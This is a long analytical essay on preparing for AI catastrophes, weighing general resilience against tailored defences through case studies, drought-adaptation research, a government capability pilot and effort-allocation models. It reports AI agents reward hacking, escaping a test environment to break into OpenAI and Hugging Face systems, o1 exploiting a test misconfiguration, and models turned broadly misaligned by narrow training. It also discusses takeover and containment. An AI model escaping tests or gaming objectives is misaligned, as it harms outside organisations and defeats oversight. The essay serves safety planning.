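In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. Training did not have the same effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter.

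The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

Safety researchers had long warned about misalignment in general, and Evan Hubinger's estimates from early 2024 even allowed for training that brings out a malicious character. But hardly anyone seems to have expected that training on a few thousand pieces of bad code would produce something similar.

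This supports testing models broadly after any new training, even if the training looks harmless. A test limited to code would have missed the model's views on enslaving humans, while a broad test could catch them whatever their cause. Broad testing applies across different kinds of misalignment, but it wouldn't help against a terrorist or a coup.

Once researchers know about a surprise, they can also design a tailored measure for it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other ways. They reduced the effect by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, much as a stated purpose had made the insecure code harmless in the control experiment. They could do this because the problem appeared in a laboratory, where it did no damage.

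### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they did this because they were trying to solve the test.

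*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent had gone rogue and said, "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Safety researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. They have warned about it for at least a decade, and OpenAI describes it as a common problem in training and testing.

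There was also a close precedent for this kind of failure. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model, during a hacking test, had found that the computer it was supposed to attack wasn't running. The model used a configuration mistake to reach the system that ran the test and got the answer from there. The incident did no damage outside the test.

Planners had not predicted every part of the route the agents took in July 2026, which included a previously unknown flaw in internal software. But the agents had already used the same software in unexpected ways to communicate with each other in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. These warnings may have been less clear at the time than they are now, because an outage can look like an ordinary fault at first.

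The incident therefore looks mainly like an unheeded threat. It also resembles an unfunded one, because OpenAI had a defence but wasn't using it where it was needed. The company says the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

Limiting the damage did not require predicting the particular flaw. OpenAI now recommends several independent layers of security, so that one unknown flaw is not enough for an agent to escape. It also plans closer monitoring and a more centralised response to incidents. Some of these measures, such as monitoring the reasoning that models write out, are tailored to misaligned models. Other precautions are more general. For example, removing the login credentials that the agents used, which other organisations had left exposed on the internet, would have protected those organisations from human criminals too.

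In both AI cases, researchers had predicted the class of failure but not the full route to it, so neither was an unimagined threat. But two incidents are weak evidence about the future, and a threat that nobody has imagined can't appear in records until it happens.

### Slow and indirect paths

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) that people who study human extinction pay too much attention to dramatic hazards, such as an asteroid or a hostile superintelligence. Disaster researchers also consider a society's vulnerability and its exposure to the hazard. A civilisation could end in a "boring" way, through slow, indirect processes that leave it unable to survive a shock it could once have withstood.

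Covid-19 shows how much vulnerability can matter, although it came nowhere near ending civilisation. British hospitals were running close to capacity before the virus arrived, and high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made the population more vulnerable. The lockdown also did harm, contributing to a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Planners had never assessed that risk because they had not planned for a lockdown.

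An AI catastrophe could develop in a similar way. Suppose most hospitals came to rely on the same AI system, and their staff forgot how to work without it. Any of a cyberattack, a faulty update or a misaligned model could then cause much the same disaster. Hospitals that kept some staff trained to work without the system would be safer in each case. This is a strong argument for general measures, because a planner can see the dependence without knowing which shock will come.

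The obvious reply is that the list of possible shocks and weaknesses is endless, so it gives planners no guidance. Katharine Hammond, who ran Britain's emergency planning secretariat before the pandemic, told the inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen, and that her staff didn't have the capacity to study many pandemic scenarios. Very broad categories can also give false reassurance. In 2019 the Welsh government's main risk register covered every kind of civil emergency with the phrase "disruption event" and didn't consider pandemic influenza separately. The government's most senior official later admitted that the risks had been too generalised.

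Hallett recommends a wider range of scenarios, which hedges across named threats. Several of her witnesses preferred to build capabilities that a government could combine in different ways. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said it was impossible to keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some generic capabilities were important for all of them.

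Planners have fewer cases to prepare for if they start from effects instead of causes. Richard Hughes, who chaired Britain's budget forecaster, told the inquiry that it may be hard to predict when a catastrophe will come but possible to anticipate its broad effects. Many different emergencies would keep staff at home, fill hospitals or cut off suppliers. Yet when the National Audit Office looked at the government's review of 76 pandemic plans, only nine had mostly or fully considered what to do if suppliers or delivery partners failed. Planners can fix this gap without predicting the next disease. An AI takeover is harder to plan for in this way, because it might leave people unable to carry out the plan.

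## What climate adaptation research found about general and specific capacity

Climate researchers study a choice like the one in AI safety planning, between general and tailored preparation. They can interview households after a drought to find out how each kind worked, whereas nobody can compare societies that did and didn't prepare for an AI takeover. Some of their most detailed evidence comes from north-east Brazil, where poor farmers became much better off between two droughts.

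### Generic and specific capacity

Eakin, Lemos and Nelson (2014), in *Differentiating capacities as a means to sustainable climate change adaptation*, divide the capacity to adapt into two forms. Generic capacity comes from meeting basic development goals. It includes income, education, health, political voice and working institutions, and it helps people cope with many kinds of trouble, from a flood to a fall in crop prices. Specific capacity, such as irrigation, drought forecasts or crop insurance, is what people need to manage a particular climate threat. Infrastructure researchers make a similar distinction. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) contrasts general resilience, which applies to any disruption, with resilience "of what to what", such as a power system's resilience to extreme wind.

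Specific capacity corresponds closely to a tailored measure. Generic capacity is only one kind of general measure, the broad kind Nick Beckstead meant when he discussed better education. A national emergency centre is also a general measure, but it isn't generic capacity because it exists only to respond to disasters.

The 2014 paper considers the four combinations of high or low general and specific capacity. Places high in both do best. Lemos, Agrawal and colleagues call this a "virtuous cycle" in *Building Adaptive Capacity to Climate Change in Less Developed Countries*. For example, a family with some savings can afford to act on a drought forecast, and acting on it protects the savings.

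A rich place can still neglect a particular threat. CCAFS's *Get the basics right, or add adaptation?*, a newsletter article about the 2014 paper, calls this the "safe development paradox", in which prosperity makes people complacent. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005 despite the wealth of the United States.

Poor places can also have good defences against one threat. After a cyclone killed over half a million people in 1970, Bangladesh built shelters and artificial hills, and during the great flood of 1998 it avoided a famine like the one in 1974. But Lemos and colleagues point out that families had to borrow six to eight times as much as they received in relief. Fifteen months later, nearly two thirds of the flood-exposed households in the poorest 40 per cent were still in debt, owing an average of about one and a half months' spending. The defences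 had saved lives, but debt left many families less able to cope with the next flood.

Very poor households can fall into a poverty trap, where they have too few assets to rebuild their wealth. In the Ethiopian drought of 1998–2000, many herders ate less to avoid selling their animals, but still ended up too poor to recover. A society can also fall into a rigidity trap. In a model by the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and a co-author, too much control keeps people from adapting and makes a catastrophic breakdown more likely.

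### Two droughts in Ceará

In *The limits of poverty reduction in support of climate change adaptation*, Nelson, Lemos and Eakin (2016) studied the droughts of 1998 and 2012 in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where most farmers have no irrigation. They surveyed 484 farming households after the first drought and 480 after the second, choosing names at random from the lists of rural workers' unions. Both samples came from the same six municipalities, each in a different climate zone.

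In the years between, Brazil had introduced Bolsa Família, which pays poor families if their children attend school and get vaccinated. By 2012 the farmers were much better off, but more of them were short of food.

| | 1998 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income per person, adjusted for inflation | R$668 | R$1,501 |
| Households with transport, mostly motorcycles | 24% | 61% |
| Adults with a high school education | 4% | 15% |
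| Households with irrigation | 17% | 24% |
| Households in debt | 21% | 44% |
| Food-insecure households | 22% | 35% |

Nelson and colleagues counted a household as food insecure if the drought had made it eat less, eat worse food or rely on others for help with food.

Within each year, better-off households were less vulnerable. A household was less likely to be food insecure if it owned more durable goods and farm equipment, or got more of its income from a government pension. Education made no measurable difference. But the population as a whole was more vulnerable in 2012 than in 1998, when it was much poorer.

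Irrigation made little difference to food insecurity in 1998 but a large difference in 2012. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for irrigation in 2012 was −0.755, so a household with irrigation had about $e^{-0.755} = 0.47$ times the odds of being food insecure as a similar household without it.

Yet few households had spent their extra income on protection. The share with irrigation rose by only seven percentage points in 14 years. In 2012, 38 per cent were enrolled in an insurance scheme, but none had been paid by the time of the survey, just after the harvest. The state issued seasonal forecasts, but over 98 per cent of farmers relied on their own observations to decide when to plant. Some didn't trust the forecasts, and others had to plant even if they expected a drought.

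### What the comparison can't separate

The two droughts were very different. Nelson and colleagues describe both as severe, but they also report a rainfall index in which zero is normal and −2 is extremely dry. Averaged across the six municipalities, the index for February to April was 0.04 in 1998 and −1.60 in 2012. Rainfall in those months was therefore about normal in the first year and far below normal in the second. (The published figures for January to March are almost identical to those for April to June, which looks like a mistake, so they are little help.)

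The regression doesn't include the index because there were too few values to use. It adjusts for the year instead, which combines the effects of the weather and everything else that changed. In the regression, a household without irrigation had five times the odds of being food insecure in 2012 as a similar household in 1998. For a household with irrigation, the odds were about 1.7 times as high. In the whole sample, the odds only about doubled, from 0.28 to 0.54. Households' gains, such as more assets, plausibly protected them, but not enough to make up for a much worse year.

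The government had also gradually ended its emergency drought programmes after introducing Bolsa Família, and offered insurance, seed, animal feed and water storage instead. In earlier droughts, the emergency programmes had handed out food and paid people to do public works, although politicians often used this aid to buy loyalty. Nelson and colleagues suggest that losing the aid may partly explain the rise in food insecurity, but they can't tell from their data how much was due to this loss and how much to the drought.

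The study also can't show what the cash transfers achieved, because it has no comparison group of similar households that didn't get them, and the final regression gives no separate estimate for Bolsa Família. Without the payments, food insecurity in 2012 might have been much worse.

The measure of food insecurity is also broad. A family that stopped eating meat counts the same as one that skipped meals, and a family that has become richer may have more meat to give up. Earlier droughts were much worse, as the title of Inter Press Service's *No More Mass Deaths from Drought in Northeast Brazil* (2016) indicates.

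The study is therefore good evidence that general prosperity doesn't guarantee safety from a particular threat, but weak evidence that it doesn't help. It also doesn't show that Brazil should have spent the money on irrigation instead.

### Do the two capacities reinforce each other?

Two capacities are complements if having one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if having one makes the other less necessary. Lemos and colleagues argue that a household often needs some generic capacity before it can use a specific measure. A farmer who can't afford different seed gains nothing from a forecast. Working institutions can also make specific measures possible. During a severe drought in 2001, Ceará's water agencies paid rice growers to give up their water so that fruit orchards would survive. Reforms that brought water users into the decisions had made this deal possible, though poorer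 users still had little say.

A second study from Ceará, by Lemos, Lo and colleagues (2016), found that households with higher incomes were more likely to have irrigation. Irrigation can raise a farm's income, but the link also held for income that doesn't depend on the weather, so higher incomes probably did help households get irrigation. The study concluded that Bolsa Família had raised incomes, but not enough to protect families from food insecurity during droughts.

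Thiault (2019), in *Generic and specific facets of vulnerability for analysing trade‐offs and synergies*, used surveys of 446 members and leaders of 42 fishing unions in Chile to study two threats, poaching and unstable prices. Generic capacity, such as assets and good organisation, probably helped fishers build specific capacity against both threats. Preparing for one threat did not weaken their preparation for the other. But fishers with more capacity were no less exposed to either threat, which suggests that something kept them from using that capacity.

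These results mostly show that people with more generic capacity also acquire more specific capacity. A stricter test of whether the two are complements would be whether irrigation protects rich households better than poor ones, which these results don't show. Nelson and colleagues let the effect of irrigation differ between years in their regression, but not between richer and poorer households.

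Other studies found more benefit from general support than the Ceará studies did. *Drought adaptation and development* examined irrigated farms in Pernambuco, also in north-east Brazil, during the 2011–2013 drought. It found that anti-poverty programmes had made farmers less vulnerable to the climate, although they were not designed to, and that jobs in clothing production gave farmers a second income. These farmers already had irrigation, so the results may be compatible with those from Ceará.

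*Building resilience to climate risks through social protection* reports that people in East Africa who received regular cash payments used some of the money to prepare for shocks, by saving or buying livestock. In Turkana, in northern Kenya, a quarter of recipients shared their payments with others, partly so they could ask for help later. According to *Climate change, cash transfers and health*, payments to Kenyan families also reduced child labour during severe droughts. So cash can protect people from some of the harm of drought without a separate drought programme.

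A programme meant to increase general prosperity can weaken specific defences. Clay and King (2019), in *Smallholders’ uneven capacities to adapt to climate change amid Africa’s ‘green revolution’*, studied four communities in Rwanda, where the government made farmers combine their land and grow crops that officials chose. The programme disrupted seed sharing and farmers' own choice of what to plant, which had helped them manage the risk of bad weather. Households with enough land, labour and outside income could replace these practices with crop insurance, commercial farming or trees for timber. Most of the others became poorer with each drought or flood. According to CCAFS, programmes that promoted hybrid maize in Mexico similarly increased the risk for small farmers without savings or insurance, who would have been safer with local varieties.

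*What shapes vulnerability and risk management in semi-arid India?* (Singh, Solomon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2014 framework to three dry regions of India and found that most people were reacting to short-term changes in the weather rather than adapting for the long term. *Climate Immobility Traps* (2024) examined a slightly different choice, whether households respond to climate shocks by moving away or by adapting where they are, and found that the two are substitutes. Households with few assets and many past shocks were the most likely to be unable to do either.

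The studies suggest that generic and specific capacity usually support each other, but only if people can turn money and skills into protection. The Rwandan programme took away people's freedom to do this. Some researchers doubt that generic capacity is a useful idea at all, and Lemos and colleagues cite one argument that a capacity to adapt to many different stresses is essentially a myth. The results from Chile count against the strongest version of that claim, although they cover only two threats.

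### What carries over to AI

Several of the findings depend on the fact that droughts in Ceará recur, farmers know what they are like, and nearly everyone survives them. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, in a form nobody has seen, and leave no one able to recover.

The most important finding is that irrigation appeared valuable, but the researchers were comparing defences against drought, which they already knew was the threat. In the three-threat example, this is like knowing that threat A will happen, in which case the tailored measure is obviously best. The Ceará studies can't show how likely a planner is to choose the wrong threat, or how well generic capacity works against an unforeseen one.

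The findings about debt and poverty traps also depend on people surviving to face another shock. They are relevant to cyberattacks, since a hospital that spends its savings recovering from one attack may be unable to afford better security before the next, but they matter much less for a permanent takeover. The measurements also required survival, because Nelson and colleagues could judge households' capacity only after a real drought had tested it.

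Other findings apply even when a threat is unfamiliar or unsurvivable. One is that people with general capacity may not use it to protect themselves. Ceará's farmers had experienced drought, but few installed irrigation. Officials with no experience of an AI catastrophe have even less reason to act. British health officials had the staff to run a coronavirus exercise in 2016, but never assigned its recommendations to anyone.

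Governments may also treat a new general measure as a reason to cut an existing defence. If a foundation paid for a national AI emergency centre, the government might spend less on checking DNA orders. The foundation could reduce this risk by making its grant conditional on existing defences staying in place. The Ceará studies are not evidence against such a centre, however, because it would resemble the emergency aid that Brazil withdrew more than the higher incomes that proved insufficient.

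The need for a minimum of general capacity probably carries over too. A DNA supplier's report of a suspicious order may achieve little if no agency has the staff or legal power to investigate. In an invented example, screening DNA orders alone averts 5 per cent of the expected harm from engineered pandemics, a capable agency alone averts 10 per cent, and the two together avert 50 per cent. Screening would then add 40 percentage points in a country that already had the agency, but only 5 in one that didn't.

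## Whether general defences work across AI threats

DNA screening is more useful when an agency can act on a supplier's warning, but a government still has to decide what else that agency should be able to do and whether the same abilities would help against a runaway AI model. The most direct evidence is a pilot that Mengesha and colleagues published in August 2026, which rated government capabilities against a set of imagined AI crises. The ratings are informed guesses, because no government has yet had to respond to such a crisis.

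### How the pilot worked

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, it varied the scenarios along three axes with two values each. For biological threats, the axes were whether anyone intends the harm, whether the people using the AI are authorised to use it for that purpose, and whether access to it is concentrated or widespread. With eight combinations per class, the four classes could supply up to 32 scenarios, but the library contains 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures). If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team favoured the more severe ones.

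The method is meant to stop one kind of crisis from filling the list, as terrorism did in the older US exercise. It does not weight scenarios by probability, so a far-fetched one counts as much as a likely one.

The team listed 65 capabilities, each pairing a function with a target, such as containing a model. To rate one against a scenario, it asked three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
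- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Is it indispensable, so that the response would fail without it?

It also scored the capability's effectiveness and its harm to other people, each on a three-point scale. Raters stepped through the scenario until a well-meaning government would know it should act, would agree to act, and could reach the target. If a model had copied itself onto rented computers, for example, a government might not agree to cut them off until it had confirmed that the model was there. The rater would judge containment from that later point, when it might be less effective.

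Because the team didn't combine the answers into a single score, it could apply five decision rules to the same ratings.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
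| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | Same as load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios |

### Coordination helps often but rarely decides

Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios (about one of the 28 in the library). Containing an already deployed AI system scored highest under that rule, at 32 per cent (about nine).

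The scenarios also differed in how much preparation they required. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated were indispensable, but few were in the biological scenarios. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. Public health and security agencies could already do some of the work needed for biological and cyber threats.

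Mengesha and colleagues then looked for capabilities that existential scenarios required but merely catastrophic ones did not. They found only four: containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

These results are provisional. The team rated only a fifth of its capabilities, rated each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Covering all 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments from each rater. Rating the other 52 capabilities could add to the worst-case list, and different raters could change the order at the top of the table. The team says it isn't strongly committed to its particular rankings, and that its scales are too coarse to use for dividing a government budget. The pilot provides better evidence that the method is workable than that any particular capability deserves funding.

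### What each side can take from the pilot

One argument for general measures is that coordination ranked high under most rules. If a fuller study confirms this, a government could start on coordination before settling which threat is most likely or how much risk to accept. As cheap first steps, Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking the government's working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite Chatham House's finding that the networks used in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Covid-19 pandemic formed during those emergencies, though it would have been better to have them beforehand.

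Someone who favours concentrating can reply that coordination seldom decided the outcome, and that the crises they fear most require nearly every part of the response to work at once. If a response needs 12 capabilities, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28 per cent. Raising each to 95 per cent would increase the overall chance to 54 per cent, but a government that perfected 11 and neglected the twelfth would still fail. A modest investment in general readiness might therefore help a lot in ordinary crises but hardly at all in a takeover.

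This reply depends heavily on the word "indispensable". Raters had to answer yes or no, but in a real emergency an agency that lacked one power might partly compensate with another. The calculation is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of success, though it is a good reason to look for missing capabilities.

Containment is also only a partly general defence. Preparing to contain AI systems would hedge across three of the four threat classes. The loss-of-control and power-concentration scenarios needed all four containment capabilities, the cyber scenarios needed three, and the biological scenarios needed none. However, these ratings assume a government acting in good faith. If the people seizing power already run the government, the ability to switch off other people's AI could help them.

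Governments and companies coordinate little, even though coordination seems widely useful. Mengesha blames incentives. Everyone benefits from a better response, but the burden falls on those who slow down or pay for standby capacity. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom to bargain later. In experiments based on climate negotiations, players all wanted to avoid a catastrophic threshold but contributed too little when they didn't know where it lay.

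Mengesha's remedy is a public registry of planned responses. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each say what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside for it. The authority running the registry could then spot incompatible plans, or tasks that everyone had left to someone else. The parties wouldn't have to agree on how likely a scenario was, but they would prepare only for scenarios that someone had thought of.

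### If resilience fails against superintelligence

The strongest objection to general measures is that none of them would work against a hostile superintelligence. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) cites Yudkowsky and Soares as holding this assumption and says it is why so few people have studied how to respond to a loss of control.

Even if the objection is right, it doesn't settle how a funder should spend its money. Suppose that in the three-threat example the general measure averts none of the harm from threat A, the takeover, but still averts 35 per cent of the harm from the others. With the tailored measure unchanged at 80 per cent for A and 5 per cent for the others, the two are equally good when:

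$$80p + 5(1-p) = 35(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 30/110$, or about 27 per cent, down from 40 per cent. A funder who put the chance of A at 20 per cent should still buy the general measure if the threats are equally harmful. If a takeover would be ten times as harmful as the others, the break-even point is about 3.6 per cent, down from 6.25 per cent. The severity of a takeover therefore matters much more to the decision than whether resilience has some effect against it.

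The objection may also be wrong. Gruetzemacher adopts the *International AI Safety Report*'s distinction between losses of control that are "extremely costly" to reverse and those that are "impossible" to reverse. No emergency plan can help once a loss of control is impossible to reverse, but people may be able to act beforehand to make some of these losses extremely costly to reverse instead.

One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a rule that robots stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation from a system under human control, enforced in hardware so that software can't override it. Another is to give large power plants a physical shutdown mechanism that nobody can disable through a network. These safeguards would limit what an AI could do after it escaped its data centre, though they wouldn't make it friendly or prevent the escape. They would also help against a human attacker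 who had taken over the same machines.

RAND researchers have looked for defences that don't require people to outthink the AI. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* proposes basing them on limits that apply to any intelligence, drawn from the theory of computation, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. For example, a 128-bit encryption key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

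This approach is limited because a limit protects only the part of a system it applies to. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use can't be broken by some shortcut, people make mistakes when they install them, and someone who holds a key can be talked into misusing it. The RAND researchers treat human weakness as a separate problem and describe their central idea as a hypothesis. Replacing the controls on the world's robots and power plants could also take years, which is too slow if Paul Christiano is right about the next three years. So there is no proof that resilience would work against a superintelligence, but the evidence doesn't show that it must be worthless either.

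### Preparing to survive the response

Many losses of control would involve no hostile superintelligence. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones. For example, trading or logistics agents might react to each other so fast that nobody could intervene. The suggested defence is an automatic circuit breaker, like the rules that halt share trading after a steep fall or the systems that shut down an overheating reactor. In an accident, no AI is trying to defeat the breaker, so it only has to detect the danger and disconnect the systems. Governments could start installing them now with little political difficulty.

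An adversarial incident would call for steps of increasing severity. Authorities might begin by isolating one system, then close data centres and parts of the network, and finally shut down electricity supplies. The last step could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so leaders might refuse to take it even if it were the only way to stop a takeover.

Gruetzemacher therefore wants societies to become resilient to their own emergency measures by securing backup power and supplies of food and medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and that cutting the power would certainly stop it. Leaving the power on would mean 80 million expected deaths. If the shutdown would kill 100 million people, a leader who wanted to minimise expected deaths would leave the power on, but would cut it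 if food stocks and generators reduced the shutdown's toll to 5 million.

Ordinary disaster preparation could make a defence against extinction usable, which is a good answer to David Krueger's view that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. That is more speculative, since it depends on the AI weighing its chances and doubting it would win.

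The plan has large gaps, several of which Gruetzemacher acknowledges. It doesn't cover how to detect or confirm a loss of control, and a false alarm that led to a power shutdown would itself be a catastrophe. It barely addresses cooperation between countries, though no single country could contain a system that had spread across the world. An analysis by Michael Vermeer of RAND, which Gruetzemacher cites, found that a complete shutdown of the global network would be particularly difficult. Authorities would also have to remove the AI before lifting the restrictions, or the danger would return when power was restored.

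Governments can rehearse some of these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and recommended a response. Such exercises can test whether officials know who is in charge, but not whether a real AI would stay contained.

Some emergency preparation also looks a lot like prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen protection of model weights and training techniques. This is the kind of security that Christiano most wants AI companies to improve, so a funder could support the work without choosing between the two strategies.

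### A secure network that failed its first test

Good computer security is one of the most widely useful defences because it protects an organisation from criminals, spies and escaped AI models. But it can quickly become outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. Until April 2026, no model had finished The Last Ones, a test on a small network with weak defences. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in three of ten attempts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

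AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The simulated network followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike those in earlier tests, had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The figures below are from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

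| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

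The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. Some of its built-in protections were off for technical reasons, and its software lacked the latest updates. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which meant less to search but also fewer ways in. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or human guidance might improve it.

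Careful preparation alone therefore did not stop these models in the test. The test doesn't show whether a response team would have stopped them, and emergency response is a large part of what advocates of resilience want to fund. The median times suggest that such teams will have less time to act, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median was about a third of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that worked only in office hours could miss an entire attack.

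AISI has had to revise its own forecasts of AI cyber capability upwards. It measures the length of the security tasks that AI can complete reliably, defined as the time human experts would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An organisation planning two years ahead would expect attackers' AI to handle tasks 8 times as long on the first estimate, and about 34 times as long on the second.

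The safeguards that AISI turned off may not protect the public for long. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that models anyone can download were four to five months behind the leading closed models on 70 security tasks, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap is wider in simulated networks, so organisations may have somewhat longer before criminals can download an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, but perhaps not long enough to rebuild their systems.

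Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC was less hopeful in September. He said that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Software companies had been fixing flaws at a record rate, and attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

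Ordinary defences still matter. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, so organisations that had already fixed those were better protected. Some targets are also still too hard for the models that outsiders have tested. In the tests on real software and hardware covered in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult tier.

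A funder should therefore not assume that the general measure's 35 per cent in the three-threat example will last. Defences that have to outperform an attacker, such as network security, lose value as attackers improve unless someone keeps paying to update them. Food stocks and backup generators lose value more slowly because they limit damage whatever its cause. They would be a better purchase for a foundation that can make only one grant, while a government with a permanent budget is better placed to maintain network security.

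## Whether spreading effort dilutes it

A natural objection to hedging is that a country that secured its networks, stored food, screened DNA orders and paid for alignment research might have too few people to do any of these well. The usual reply is that work on popular threats already brings diminishing returns. Which side is right depends on how results grow with effort.

### Two shapes of returns

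In this invented example, a funder has 12 units of effort to divide among three threats. A unit might be a million dollars or ten researchers. The threats have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which reflect how likely and how harmful they are. A plan's score is the sum of each threat's weight multiplied by the chance that work on it succeeds.

Suppose first that returns diminish, and that $x$ units spent on a threat succeed with probability $1 - e^{-x/4}$. The first 4 units give a 63 per cent chance of success, the next 4 add 23 percentage points, and the 4 after that add only 9. The best plan spends about 5.9, 3.9 and 2.2 units on the three threats, so that a little more effort would be equally valuable on any of them. This plan scores 0.66, while spending everything on the first threat scores 0.48.

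Suppose instead that work on a threat fails with fewer than 8 units and succeeds with 8 or more. An even split then scores 0, and concentrating on the first threat scores 0.5.

| Budget | Plan | Score with diminishing returns | Score if each threat needs 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All on the first threat | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 4 units each | 0.63 | 0 |
| 12 | 5.9, 3.9 and 2.2 units | 0.66 | 0 |
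| 24 | All on the first threat | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 units each | 0.86 | 1 |

With 24 units the funder can pay for work on all three threats, so the dilution argument gets weaker as the budget grows. It also gets weaker as the minimum shrinks. If each threat needed only 3 units, 12 would be enough for all of them.

With diminishing returns, an even split does almost as well as the best split, so a funder who spreads effort doesn't need to know the weights precisely. Concentrating completely is right only if the first threat has at least $e^3$, or about 20, times the weight of either of the others. Someone who shares David Krueger's view of extinction may well think it does, and should then concentrate under either shape of returns.

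If other funders had already spent 7 units on the second threat and it needed 8, one more unit would be worth 0.3. The same unit would achieve nothing on the first threat if nobody else were funding it.

A funder can believe firmly in critical mass, a minimum amount of effort below which work on a problem achieves little, and still have good reason to spread, because in practice nobody knows where the minimum is. Suppose each threat has a hard minimum, and the funder's uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with an average of 4 units. The chance that $x$ units are enough is then exactly $1 - e^{-x/4}$, so each unit adds less than the one before, and spreading is again the better choice. But if the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 16 units, every unit adds the same chance of success, and the funder should spend everything on the first threat.

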